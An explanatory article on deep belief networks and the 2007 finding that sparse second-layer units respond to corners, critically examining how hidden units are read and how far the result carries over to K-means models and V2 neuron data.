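# Corner detectors in early deep belief networks and how far the finding generalises

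## Deep belief networks and the ways to read a hidden unit

A deep belief network (DBN) is a multilayer neural network that learns the statistical structure of its data without labels. Researchers train it one layer at a time, from the bottom up, and each layer learns patterns in the output of the layer below. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) introduced the method when many in the field thought it was impossible to train dense networks with many layers. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, and the Nobel Committee for Physics called such networks a milestone on the way to deep learning in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). The Committee wrote that this kind of training "picked up structures in data, such as corners in images", and that other methods later replaced it.

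In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (2007), Lee, Ekanadham and Ng reported that some second-layer hidden units in a DBN trained on small patches of natural photographs respond to corners and junctions. A hidden unit is a computing element between a network's input and its output. Hidden units have no labels, so Lee and colleagues had to infer what each one represents from its weights and from the inputs that activated it most strongly. How far their finding generalises therefore depends on how accurate those inferences are and on what we mean by "generalise".

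### From pixels to an activation

A network of this kind receives a picture as a list of numbers. Lee and colleagues cut patches of 14 by 14 pixels from photographs, so each patch became a list of 196 brightness values. The list doesn't record which pixels are neighbours. Hinton, Osindero and Teh point out that their learning algorithm would do exactly as well if the pixels of every training image were shuffled in the same fixed way. If a unit comes to respond to a short edge in one place, it does so because neighbouring pixels vary together in the data, not because anyone built in the geometry. The drawback is that the network has to learn a detector for the same feature separately at every location, as Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) explain in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*.

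A hidden unit in the first layer has one weight for each pixel and a single bias. The unit multiplies each pixel value by its weight, then adds the products and the bias to get its total input, x. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts x into a response between 0 and 1. A total input of 0 gives a response of 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −4 gives about 0.02. A strongly negative bias therefore keeps the response near 0 unless the pixels match the weights well.

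The result is the unit's activation. Each unit in a DBN is randomly either on (1) or off (0), and its activation is the probability that it is on, given the input. The unit's filter is its set of weights, drawn as an image with each weight at the position of its pixel. Papers of the period also call the filter a "basis".

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

A DBN is built from restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has one layer of visible units, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with the same weight in both directions. It is called "restricted" because units within a layer are not connected to each other.

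An RBM assigns a number called energy to each joint state of its units, and low energy means high probability. Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides of his Nobel lecture, puts the idea in plain terms for the older Hopfield network: add up the weights between all pairs of active units, call the sum the goodness of the state, and take the energy to be minus the goodness. For an RBM with on/off units, Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, writes the energy of visible states v and hidden states h as

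E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the biases and wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j. The probability of the state is e^(−E) divided by Z, the sum of e^(−E) over all possible states.

The rule for the activation follows from this definition in two steps. Hold the image fixed and switch hidden unit j from off to on. The energy changes by −(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ) whatever the other hidden units are doing, because no connection links them to unit j. The odds of on against off are therefore e raised to the power bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ, and turning odds into a probability gives

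P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = logistic(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

which is the weighted sum and squeeze described above. One pass over the pixels yields the activation of every hidden unit exactly.

Brightness in photographs varies continuously, so for natural images Lee and colleagues used visible units that take any real value, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The rule for hidden units is the same except that the total input is divided by σ², so a smaller σ makes a unit switch more sharply. When this network generates an image from its hidden units, the expected value of each pixel is its bias plus its weights from the hidden units that are on. Switching on a hidden unit therefore adds its filter to the image, so the filter shows both what excites the unit and what the unit contributes to a reconstruction.

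### Contrastive divergence and greedy stacking

Training should make the network assign high probability to the training images. The ideal change to the weight between pixel i and hidden unit j is how often the two are on together when training images drive the network, minus how often they are on together when the network runs freely. Estimating the second average takes a very long run of alternating updates, because the network has to reach its own distribution. Contrastive divergence cuts the run short. It sets the visible units to a training image, samples the hidden units, uses them to reconstruct the image, and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction, which replaces the free run. Hinton says in the guide that this only crudely approximates the right gradient, and cites a proof by Ilya Sutskever and Tijmen Tieleman that it does not follow the gradient of any function.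 It works well enough in practice, particularly when the aim is to supply features to a further layer. But there is no clean objective from which to deduce what the hidden units will come to represent, so someone has to inspect them to find out.

A DBN is built by training a stack of RBMs one at a time. The first RBM is trained on the images, and its weights are then frozen. Every training image is run through it, and the resulting hidden-unit activations become the visible data for a second RBM. This can be repeated for as many layers as desired. The procedure is "greedy" because each layer's weights are learned without considering later layers. Hinton and colleagues built a network this way for handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. After a slower round of fine-tuning, it misclassified 1.25% of the test digits, compared with about 1.5% for the best ordinary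 networks not tailored to the task.

Hinton and colleagues also proved that adding a layer greedily, if done properly, never lowers a certain lower bound on the probability of the training data. An RBM's weights define both how hidden states produce images and how often each hidden state occurs. *Deep belief networks* (Hinton, 2009) explains that adding the next layer leaves the way hidden states produce images unchanged, but gives a better model of how often each hidden state occurs. The proof assumes exact maximum-likelihood learning, so the guarantee does not hold when training uses contrastive divergence, as Hinton and colleagues acknowledge.

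In a single RBM, a hidden unit's activation is the exact probability that the unit is on. Once more layers are added on top, the correct probability for a lower unit also depends on those layers, but the usual single pass from bottom to top ignores them. The activations people report for a DBN come from this pass, so they only approximate the probabilities under the whole model.

### Why deeper filters are not pictures

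In the first layer, among all inputs with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one proportional to a unit's weights gives the unit its highest total input. The logistic function always increases, so this input also gives the highest activation. A picture of the weights therefore shows the unit's preferred image, up to contrast. Hinton recommends displaying filters as a routine check on training, but warns that using different grey scales for different units can be very misleading.

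A second-layer unit's weights attach to first-layer units, which have no positions in an image, so the weights can't be drawn directly as a picture. If the first layer passed on its weighted sums unchanged, the two layers would be equivalent to a single filter that could be drawn, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of pixels is itself a weighted sum of pixels. But the first layer applies a logistic function to its sums, so no single linear filter is equivalent to the two layers.

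Suppose a second-layer unit has a bias of −4.5 and a weight of 3 from each of two edge units, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge that meets it. With one edge present, the total input is about 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 and the activation is about 0.18. With both present, the input is about 1.5 and the activation about 0.82. If the horizontal edge is shown alone at twice the contrast, the second-layer unit stays near 0.18, because the horizontal edge unit was already almost certainly on and cannot go above 1. In a purely linear network, the doubled edge would count for as much as the two edges together. The second-layer unit needs both lines, and is therefore a corner unit, because of the nonlinearity that a picture of summed weights leaves out.

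### Four ways to read a deeper unit

The quickest way to picture a deeper unit is to multiply each first-layer filter by its weight to that unit and add up the results. Lee and colleagues drew their second-layer units this way, and beside each drawing they showed the few first-layer filters with the strongest connections. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) point out that it is unclear how many filters to keep, that keeping very few can mislead, and that the method bypasses the nonlinearity. They also show that it should roughly work when the first-layer units are not saturated, meaning stuck near 0 or 1. The combined filter then approximates the direction in which a small change to the image raises the deeper unit's total input fastest. This condition is hard to meet in the 2007 network, because its training included a penalty that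 kept most units off most of the time. The slope of the logistic function is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 but only about 0.02 at an activation of 0.02, so for any particular image a few first-layer units matter far more than the combined picture suggests.

Testing the unit with designed shapes avoids that problem because it involves running the network. The experimenter draws a family of stimuli, such as pairs of lines meeting at different angles, computes the first layer's activations for each, feeds those to the second layer and notes which shape activates the unit most. The experimenter controls exactly how two stimuli differ, which no collection of photographs allows. However, the method can only identify the best stimulus within the family. A unit tested only on angles will appear to prefer one of them, even if some other kind of shape would activate it more strongly.

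The practice comes from neuroscience, where researchers record from a neuron while an animal looks at shapes. Neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, respond to edges of a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field, and the first-layer filters of many networks resemble these neurons. V2 receives input from V1. Researchers are much less certain which stimuli V2 neurons respond to most strongly, though some respond to angles. The 2007 paper compares the network's second layer with V2, which is why its title mentions V2.

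A researcher with a dataset can instead run thousands of real images through the network and keep the top-activating examples, the few that activate the unit most strongly. This requires no guess about shapes and uses only inputs that actually occur. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties. The researcher has to decide how many examples to keep and what they have in common, and often only part of each image causes the high activation, with nothing to mark which part. The examples are also a very small share of the evidence. The top nine of the 100,000 patches on which Lee and colleagues trained would be fewer than one in ten thousand, and they would not show which inputs activate the unit moderately strongly.

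The remaining method, activation maximisation, synthesises an input. It starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to raise the unit's activation, while holding the overall strength of the image fixed. It accounts for the nonlinearity and needs neither test shapes nor a dataset, but the result may not resemble any image the network would receive.

All four methods try to identify what excites a unit most, which isn't enough to show that the unit is selective. A selective unit must also respond weakly to everything else, and a unit that responds most strongly to a clear corner can respond nearly as strongly to many other inputs.

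### Three meanings of "generalise"

A unit that responds best to a right angle among the shapes in one test may not behave like a corner unit on other inputs, such as photographs, thicker lines, or the same corner moved two pixels to the left. One can check this by keeping the network fixed and changing only the stimuli. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* presents tests of this sort, which measure how well learned features keep their response when the input is transformed. This stability grew only modestly with depth in stacked autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, but grew substantially with each layer in convolutional DBNs, which apply the same filters at every position in the image.

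Other networks or learning rules may not produce corner units from the same kind of images. In the 2007 paper, a DBN built from ordinary RBMs, without the penalty that keeps units mostly off, learned hardly any corner units. The Nobel Committee's remark about corners is broader than that result supports.

What a hidden unit learns also depends on the kind of data. A single sparse RBM trained on handwritten digits learned filters that Lee and colleagues describe as pen strokes, while one trained on patches of photographs learned oriented edges. A second layer may naturally learn to detect corners in images where edges often meet. Corners have no obvious counterpart in text, so for a network that processes text, one can only ask whether the same way of reading units works.

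Evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, if a hundred separately trained networks all contained units that responded most strongly to right angles in the same test, that would show the finding is robust across networks, but not whether any of those units stays inactive when an image contains no corner.

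## The 2007 study that reported corner units

Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether a deep network trained on photographs resembles the visual cortex beyond its first stage, V1. In 1998, J. H. van Hateren and A. van der Schaaf had compared V1 recordings with the filters that independent component analysis (ICA) learns from photographs, and found a close match. ICA breaks images into parts that are as statistically independent as possible. As far as Lee and colleagues knew, nobody had seriously tried a similar comparison between a deep learning algorithm and V2, the next stage. They trained a network with two hidden layers, treated the first as a model of V1 and the second as a model of V2, and looked for measurements of V2 neurons to compare with the second layer. They found two usable sets. The study's main test used the one from an experiment with pairs of lines meeting at an angle.

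### The sparsity penalty

Most researchers who had trained ordinary RBMs on photographs got diffuse filters spread over the whole patch, not edges. Methods that did find edges, such as ICA and sparse coding, describe each image with a few strongly active elements and leave the rest near zero. Lee and colleagues therefore added a term to the RBM's training objective that keeps each hidden unit off most of the time. For m training patches and n hidden units, training tries to minimise

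−Σₗ log Σₕ P(v⁽ˡ⁾, h) + λ Σⱼ ( p − (1/m) Σₗ E[hⱼ | v⁽ˡ⁾] )²

The first term depends on how well the network models the images. P(v⁽ˡ⁾, h) is the probability of patch l together with an on/off pattern h of the hidden units, and summing over all patterns gives the probability of the patch. Because of the minus sign, the term gets smaller as the training patches become more probable. An ordinary RBM is trained with only this term.

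The second term is the sparsity penalty. E[hⱼ | v⁽ˡ⁾] is the activation of hidden unit j on patch l, and its average over all patches is the fraction of patches on which the unit is on. The penalty squares the difference between this average and the sparsity target p, sums the squares over all n units, and multiplies the sum by λ, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to likelihood. Lee and colleagues used p = 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second, with λ = 1/p, so λ was 50 and 20. With 400 units in the first layer, a target of 0.02 means about eight are on for an average patch.

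Because the gap is squared, a unit that is on too rarely also incurs a penalty. But the penalty constrains only a unit's average activation. A unit could reach 0.02 by having an activation of 0.02 on every patch, which would carry no information, or by being fully on for 2,000 of the 100,000 patches and off for the rest. Lee (2010) explains in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations*, a doctoral thesis that retells the study, that the likelihood term still encourages a unit's activation to vary from image to image.

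Training alternates two steps. A contrastive divergence update changes all the weights and biases, and then a step that reduces the penalty changes only the biases of the hidden units. Lee and colleagues worked with batches of 200 patches. An average over so few patches gives a biased estimate of the penalty's gradient, and they hoped to limit the harm by leaving the weights out of the second step. Lee gives a simplified form of that step:

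change in bⱼ ∝ p − (average activation of unit j)

The penalty lowers a unit's bias when the unit is on too often and raises it when the unit is on too rarely. The original experiments used a slightly more complicated formula, but this one gave qualitatively the same results. Because the penalty changes only the biases, it affects the weights indirectly. Once a unit has a low bias, only patches that match its filter well turn it on, and those patches have the most influence on how its weights change next.

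### The network and its weight pictures

The 100,000 patches came from random positions in 2,000 photographs of natural scenes compiled by van Hateren. Photographs have much more contrast in coarse patterns than in fine detail, so Lee and colleagues evened this out beforehand with a standard filter, a step called whitening. The first sparse RBM had 196 visible units, one per pixel, and 400 hidden units. Nearly all the filters that Lee and colleagues display are short oriented edges, each confined to part of the patch.

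They then froze this layer and trained a second sparse RBM on its activations, treating them as real-valued. Treating them as on/off gave very similar results, except that the second-layer weights were less sparse. The paper shows 200 second-layer units and does not separately state how many the layer had.

Most of the weights into a second-layer unit were close to zero, and a few were strongly positive or negative. In the weighted-sum drawings of some units, the strongest first-layer filters lay end to end, so the sum looked like a longer edge, which Lee and colleagues call a contour. In others, the filters pointed in different directions and met, so the sum looked like a corner or a crossing. These drawings are the first line of evidence that the second layer contains units for junctions. Lee and colleagues judged them by eye and did not count how many units were of each kind.

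The drawings leave out the bias, so they can't show whether a unit needs both edges to activate or only one. As a second line of evidence, Lee and colleagues measured the units' activations on test shapes taken from work on monkeys.

### How V2 neurons respond to angles

In *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2*, Ito and Komatsu (2004) recorded from 114 V2 neurons while two macaques performed a task that kept their gaze fixed. Each test shape was a pair of straight half-lines that started at the centre of the neuron's receptive field (the region of the visual field where a stimulus can excite the neuron) and extended past its edge. The two half-lines pointed in different directions, chosen from 12 spaced 30 degrees apart, which gives 66 pairs. Ito and Komatsu also showed each half-line alone.

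Of the 114 neurons, 91 responded selectively to the angles. Forty-one of them responded selectively to a wide angle, between 60 and 150 degrees, and this response was distinct from their response to a straight line or a sharp 30-degree angle. About a quarter were highly selective for one angle.

Ito and Komatsu also showed the half-lines alone. A neuron's preferred half-line usually matched one or both arms of its preferred angle, and angle-selective neurons responded about as strongly to their preferred half-line as to their preferred angle. Ito and Komatsu therefore concluded that these neurons are "unlikely to be specific angle detectors".

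A neuron can prefer one angle to all the others and yet respond just as well to half of it. Ito's project summary in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, describes a model that could explain this. Preferred half-lines excite the neuron, other half-lines inhibit it, and it does not respond when the total is below zero. A preferred half-line therefore gives a strong response alone but a weak one when joined to an inhibitory half-line. The model accounted for the responses of 73 of the 91 neurons to all 66 angles and 12 half-lines. The summary also reports that neurons with a preferred angle of 60 or 120 degrees are rare in V1, so this preference seems to arise mostly in V2.

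Ito and Komatsu summarised each neuron with an angle profile, a grid in which each cell is one test shape made of two lines. The direction of one line changes from column to column, and the direction of the other changes from row to row. Along one diagonal the angle rotates but keeps its width, and along the other it opens or closes but keeps pointing the same way. The grid is symmetric because swapping the two lines gives the same shape.

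A neuron driven by a single line produces a stripe of strong responses along one row or column of the grid. A neuron driven by either of two lines produces two stripes that cross at its preferred angle. A neuron that responds to only one angle produces a small spot, and Lee and colleagues reported 29 such neurons. No neuron's responses stretched further along a diagonal than along a row or column, so each neuron preferred particular lines in particular directions rather than right angles in general.

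Boynton and Hegdé (2004), in *Visual Cortex*, a commentary on the monkey experiment, showed that a simple model can produce the crossed stripes. Their model V2 neuron adds up the responses of two V1 neurons, each tuned to one orientation, and its profile closely resembled that of one of the recorded neurons. The model can't explain the neurons that respond to a combination of lines but not well to each line alone, which require some nonlinear step between V1 and V2.

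### The angle test on the network

Lee and colleagues generated the same angles as images of 14 by 14 pixels. They first had to set the contrast, because a line drawn on a blank background has a very different range of brightness from a photograph, and the network had only received photographs. They drew each shape as a mask of ones and zeros and multiplied it by a constant. They chose the constant using single bars at every position and orientation, so that the top 0.5% of these bars gave first-layer units an activation above 0.5.

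Next they presented all the shapes at closely spaced positions across the patch to find where each unit's activation was highest. They centred the shapes there for every later measurement, much as Ito and Komatsu centred each angle on the neuron's receptive field. The results therefore do not show how a unit responds when the corner moves away from that position.

As in the monkey study, they then removed units that did not respond strongly to edges or corners. To find these units, they made random blobs by smoothly enlarging grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 random brightness values to 14 by 14 pixels. They scaled the blobs so that about 5% of the second-layer units gave their highest response to a blob, and excluded those units. This exclusion can't have produced the main result, because if 17% of the remaining units prefer angles near 90 degrees, then at least 16% of all the units do.

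Finally, they drew an angle profile for each remaining unit and measured its tolerance. Starting from the shape with the highest activation, they counted how many shapes along each row, column or diagonal gave more than 80% of that peak. A count of 1 means the response falls below 80% as soon as the shape changes in that way. A high count along a row means one line can turn freely while the response stays high.

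The grid size is a little unclear. Lee and colleagues describe the profiles as 36 by 36, which suggests steps of 10 degrees, but they took the shapes from an experiment with 12 directions. Their tolerance counts run from 1 to 11, which fits 12 directions, because each line can then form an angle with 11 others. They may have used a finer grid for the pictures than for the counts, but they do not explain the difference.

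### Two units with the same peak

A constructed example shows what these measurements can and can't reveal. It has two second-layer units. In each unit, a horizontal line and a vertical line each add 4 to the total input, and lines in other directions add nothing. The units differ only in their bias, which is −2 in the first and −6 in the second.

| Shape | Unit with bias −2 | Unit with bias −6 |
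|---|---|---|
| Neither line | input −2, activation 0.12 | input −6, activation 0.002 |
| One of the two lines | input 2, activation 0.88 | input −2, activation 0.12 |
| Both lines | input 6, activation 0.998 | input 2, activation 0.88 |
| One line as a share of the peak | 88% | 14% |

Both units respond most strongly to the same corner, and their identical weights produce identical weight pictures. But the unit with bias −2 is nearly as active for one line as for the corner, so a high activation indicates only that at least one of the lines is present. The unit with bias −6 is highly active only when both lines are present. Sorting units by their preferred angle would put the two in the same category.

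The tolerance counts do separate these two units. In the unit with bias −2, the activation stays at or above 88% of the peak when one line is fixed and the other turns to any direction. All 11 angles in that row pass the 80% threshold, and the profile shows two crossed stripes. In the unit with bias −6, every angle except the peak gives 14% or less, so the count is 1 and the profile shows a single spot.

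This separation depends on the threshold and the contrast, both chosen by the experimenter. With a threshold of 90% instead of 80%, the unit with bias −2 would also have a count of 1. If fainter shapes made each line add 2 instead of 4, one line would give that unit 0.50, only 57% of its peak of 0.88 with both lines, and the unit would pass as highly selective. Lee and colleagues found that their results hardly changed with σ or λ. They do not report repeating the test at other contrasts.

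Inhibition makes the counts harder to interpret. Suppose that in the unit with bias −2, every line in a wrong direction subtracts 3. The horizontal line together with a wrong line now gives a total input of −2 + 4 − 3 = −1 and an activation of 0.27, which is only 27% of the peak. The tolerance count drops to 1 and the profile shows a neat spot. Yet the horizontal line alone still gives 88% of the peak, because no wrong line suppresses the unit. Ito and Komatsu's neurons behaved much like this. The only way to detect the effect is to show single lines, but the angle test on the network used pairs. The second-layer units had strong negative weights that could produce this effect, and Lee and colleagues do not report how each unit's response to its best angle compares with its response to that angle's arms.

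The sparsity penalty acts directly on the bias, but it does not settle the question either, because it limits a unit's average activation without ensuring that the unit responds only to a combination of lines. The penalty would lower the bias of the first unit in the table, whose activation is 0.12 even on a blank patch, well above the target of 0.05. But a unit could have a bias of −5, with each line adding 8. Its activation would be below 0.01 on a blank patch and 0.95 with one line. If one line or the other appeared in about one patch in 22, the unit's average activation would be close to 0.05, so the penalty would have almost no effect on it, even though either line alone turns it on.

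### How many units preferred angles near 90 degrees

In the network trained with the sparsity penalty, 17% of the second-layer units responded most strongly to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees. The figure was 2% in a network of ordinary RBMs and 22% among the monkey neurons. The monkey figure is lower than the 36% in Ito and Komatsu's own summary because their summary includes angles up to 150 degrees and uses a different criterion.

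The gap between 2% and 17% is the more informative comparison, since both networks learned from photographs and were given the same test. With long training and careful settings, Lee and colleagues also got ordinary RBMs to learn oriented edges in the first layer, but the second layer still had hardly any units that preferred angles near 90 degrees. A lack of edges therefore can't explain the lack of corner units, and the penalty made a difference to how the second layer combined edges. Later researchers examined whether such units can arise without the penalty by running the angle test on other learning rules, including the simple clustering method K-means.

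The agreement between 17% and 22% is weaker evidence than it looks. The monkey figure comes from 114 neurons and has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a wide range of networks would have matched it. The stimuli also differed, since the half-lines in the monkey experiment extended beyond the receptive field, whereas the network's lines had to end at the border of a small patch.

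In both the network and the monkeys, fewer units peaked between 60 and 120 degrees than would if each unit's preferred pair of directions were random. Of the 66 pairs of directions, 12 form an angle of 60 degrees, 12 form 90 and 12 form 120, so a random choice would fall in this range 55% of the time, or 36% if one of the two end points is excluded. Most units peaked at sharper or wider angles, which are closer to a single line. This would be expected if many second-layer units respond mainly to one elongated edge, as the weight pictures of contours suggest.

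The 17% figure also depends only on where a unit's response peaks, so it could include all the kinds of unit in the constructed example. Lee and colleagues judge that the network matches the monkey data fairly well along many dimensions, but they plot tolerance counts and preferred angles as separate distributions over all the units. A reader therefore can't tell how many of the 17% had a narrow profile and how many kept responding when one of the lines turned. The distributions are averages over ten trials, but they do not specify whether they trained a new network for each trial, which would have been some evidence that the result is repeatable.

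The paper shows the full angle profiles of four units, described as fairly typical. Each profile peaks at the shape whose lines coincide with the unit's strongest first-layer filters, so the drawings were a good guide to the preferred shapes of these four units. The paper doesn't report how often that held across the whole layer.

### Bars, arcs and three-armed stars

The second test used other shapes as well as angles. It followed an experiment in *Selectivity for Complex Shapes in Primate Visual Area V2* (2000), in which Jay Hegdé and David Van Essen presented V2 neurons with a large set of gratings and contour shapes. Several of the neurons responded most strongly to angles, and others to intersections, circles, arcs, or stars with three or five arms. Lee and colleagues tested the network on some of these shapes: angles, single bars, arcs and circles, and "tri-stars", in which three line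 segments meet at a point.

Many second-layer units responded mainly to one of these classes. Some preferred single bars, some acute or obtuse angles, and some tri-stars. More units preferred acute angles than obtuse ones, and far fewer preferred tri-stars than either kind of angle. Lee and colleagues found this ordering consistent with the monkey data, but they give no percentages for this test.

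This is better evidence of corner units than the angle test alone, because the alternatives included single bars and some units still responded most strongly to an angle. But it still compares only peak responses. In the constructed example, both units with the same peak would respond more strongly to the corner than to the bar, even though a bar brings one of them to 88% of its peak. The statement that units responded "mainly" to one class suggests that the other classes produced clearly weaker responses, but figures for the second-best class would have shown how much weaker.

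The set of shapes was also limited. Boynton and Hegdé had noted that model neurons that only add up V1 responses are less selective for curved arcs than real V2 neurons are. The network's second layer might have the same weakness, and a match on angles wouldn't reveal it. Neither test used photographs, although the network had learned only from photographic patches. Lee and colleagues did not report which of these patches activated the second-layer units most, or how often those units were on for patches without a junction.

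### What Lee and colleagues claimed

The study supports the claim that some second-layer units in a sparse DBN respond most strongly to two lines meeting at an angle, when tested with drawn lines in a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. The phrase "corner detector" suggests something broader. The corner of a table or a building is a property of an object, and recognising one usually takes more context than a small patch provides. Within such a patch, the corner of a window frame, two crossing twigs and a branch passing in front of a trunk can all look like lines that meet. The network had no information to distinguish them, and Lee and colleagues did not claim that it could. They described corners, junctions and angles as combinations of edges.

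They also wrote that the results "by no means" indicate that the cortex is a sparse RBM. They took the results as suggesting that contours, corners and junctions are fundamental to the statistics of natural images. That is reasonable, but the ordinary RBMs also learned from photographs and ended up with few such units, so the structure of the images can't fully explain why the units appeared.

Later work cites the study for different things. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, which Lee and Ng co-wrote two years later, cites it as a comparison of the second layer's responses with V2, and also uses its sparsity penalty to train autoencoders. Lee's thesis reprints the 200 weight pictures and uses them to support the statement that the second layer encodes contours, angles and junctions of edges. It describes the activation tests in one paragraph and refers the reader to the 2007 paper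 for the results, so the thesis itself includes no measured response to a corner.

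## The same corner test on other learning rules, and later evidence from the brain

The 2007 study left open whether edges meet so often in photographs that most learning methods would find corners, or whether something specific to the sparse DBN produced them. Training a different learner on similar images and repeating the angle test helps to distinguish these explanations. Hu, Qi and Zhang did this with a simple clustering method in *Hierarchical K-Means Algorithm for Modeling Visual Area V2 Neurons* (2012). Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model* (2014).

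### How sparse the second layer has to be

Hu and colleagues first retrained the DBN. They cut 14-by-14-pixel patches from ten natural photographs, whitened them, and trained a first layer of 200 hidden units with a sparsity target of 0.02. They then froze that layer and trained a second layer of 200 units on top of it, with targets of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. With a second-layer target of 0.02, the weighted-sum drawings of the second-layer units look like plain edges, much like the first-layer filters. At 0.03 and 0.04, many look like corners or joined edges.

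Lee and colleagues had found hardly any corner units without a sparsity penalty, so in a DBN the penalty apparently has to be present but not too strict. The 2012 paper argues that the second layer should be less sparse than the first, while the 2014 paper puts more weight on the second layer's own sparsity level. The experiments can't show which is right, because they all used a sparsity target of 0.02 for the first layer.

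Simple arithmetic may explain why the target matters, although Hu and colleagues do not make this argument. When both layers have 200 units and a target of 0.02, the second layer can meet its target by copying the first, with each unit coming on whenever one particular edge unit does. If the second layer's target is 0.04, copying no longer works, because no single edge unit is on often enough. A second-layer unit that comes on for either of two edges can be on for up to 4% of patches, but one that needs both can be on for at most 2%, since it is never on more often than either edge alone.

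A looser target therefore favours units that a single edge can activate, and these produce the same corner-shaped drawing as units that need both edges. The same applies to the 2007 network, whose targets were 0.02 and 0.05. This argument isn't decisive, because the penalty only pushes units towards the target, and each arm of a corner may draw on several similar edge units. But the corner shapes at 0.03 and 0.04 are weak evidence that units detect a combination of edges. Hu and colleagues judged the shapes by eye and did not report an angle test on the three retrained networks.

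### Replacing the DBN with K-means

K-means sorts data into K clusters, each represented by a centroid. It alternates between assigning every patch to the nearest centroid and moving every centroid to the average of the patches assigned to it. If each cluster counts as a hidden unit, exactly one unit is on for each patch. With 200 units, the average activation is 0.005, much sparser than in the DBN.

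Hu and colleagues loosened this by turning on the L nearest clusters instead of one. Each centroid then moves to the average of all the patches that turned it on. Both steps lower the same quantity, or leave it unchanged:

J = average over patches of Σⱼ hⱼ ‖v − wⱼ‖²

Here v is the patch, wⱼ is the centroid of unit j, and hⱼ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 otherwise. With the centroids fixed, choosing the L nearest gives the smallest possible sum. With the choices fixed, moving each centroid to the average of its patches minimises their total squared distance to it. Neither step can raise J, and J can't fall forever, so the procedure converges. Unlike contrastive divergence, it has a clear objective.

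The method also enforces sparsity differently from the DBN's penalty. It fixes how many units are on for each patch, so one K-means unit may be on far more often than another.

With L = 3, the 200 first-layer centroids became oriented edges. Values of 5, 7 and 10 gave visually similar results. Once the first layer was frozen, every patch became a list of 200 zeros and ones with exactly three ones. The second layer clustered these lists, also using 200 units but with L = 10 (an average activation of 0.05). Most entries in the second-layer centroids were close to zero. Many of these centroids look like corners or joined edges when drawn as weighted sums of first-layer centroids.

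This is good evidence that the corner shapes do not require an RBM, since K-means has no energy function, biases or logistic function. But Hu and colleagues chose a less sparse second layer after seeing what worked in the DBN, so the replication wasn't blind.

The centroids have the same ambiguity as the DBN's weight pictures. Each entry in a second-layer centroid is the fraction of the unit's patches for which a particular edge unit was on. Suppose a centroid has entries of 0.5 for a horizontal edge and 0.5 for a vertical edge. Half of its patches may contain both edges and the other half neither, or half may contain only the horizontal edge and half only the vertical one. Both cases produce the same drawing of a corner, but in the second case no patch contains one.

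### The angle test on K-means units

Hu and colleagues followed the 2007 protocol in outline, but several details differed.

| | Lee and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, K-means |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs used for training | 2,000 | 10 |
| First-layer units | 400 | 200 |
| First-layer units on for a patch | about 8 on average | exactly 3 |
| Contrast of the test shapes | one constant, set using single bars | each shape scaled to zero mean and unit variance |
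| Response of a second-layer unit | activation | a constant minus the squared distance |

The last difference matters most. During training a second-layer K-means unit is either on or off, which is too coarse for an angle profile. For the test, Hu and colleagues defined the response as

r = C − ‖w − v‖²

where v is now the list of first-layer outputs and C is the largest squared distance between any second-layer unit and any test shape. Since v always contains exactly three ones, expanding the square gives

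r = (C − 3 − ‖w‖²) + 2 Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

The part in brackets is constant for each unit, so the response is a constant plus a weighted sum. The second layer has no threshold in this test, and each active edge unit adds a fixed amount. The only nonlinear step is in the first layer, where the lines compete for three places.

Suppose a unit has entries of 0.6 for a horizontal and a vertical edge and zeros elsewhere, and C is 5. Its response is 1.28 when neither edge unit is on, 2.48 when one is on and 3.68 when both are on. One edge gives 67% of the peak, so under the 80% threshold of the 2007 tolerance counts the unit would appear selective for one angle, although it only adds the two edges' contributions. With a threshold of 60%, its profile would show two crossed stripes. The K-means test therefore can't identify units that stay quiet until both lines are present. The DBN's logistic function at least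 makes such units possible.

Hu and colleagues compared their K-means results with the monkey data and the DBN on five statistics: the distribution of preferred angles and the four tolerance counts. They took the DBN curves from the 2007 paper, plotted the three sets of curves together and judged them similar. They gave no percentages or measure of the distance between curves, so there is no K-means figure to compare with the 17% for the DBN and 22% for the monkeys.

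Of the six units that Hu and colleagues describe as typical, some responded to particular angles, some to many angles, one to a particular bar, and one to either bar of its preferred angle. In a second test, they moved a small striped disc around the patch and recorded each unit's preferred orientation at each position. Some units preferred one orientation everywhere, while others preferred different orientations in different places, including two with L-shaped maps. Anzai, Peng and Van Essen had found both patterns in recordings from monkey V2, published in 2007. Because this test presents one part of the shape at a time, an L-shaped map means that each arm excites the unit when shown alone.

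### Sparse coding and ICA on the same edges

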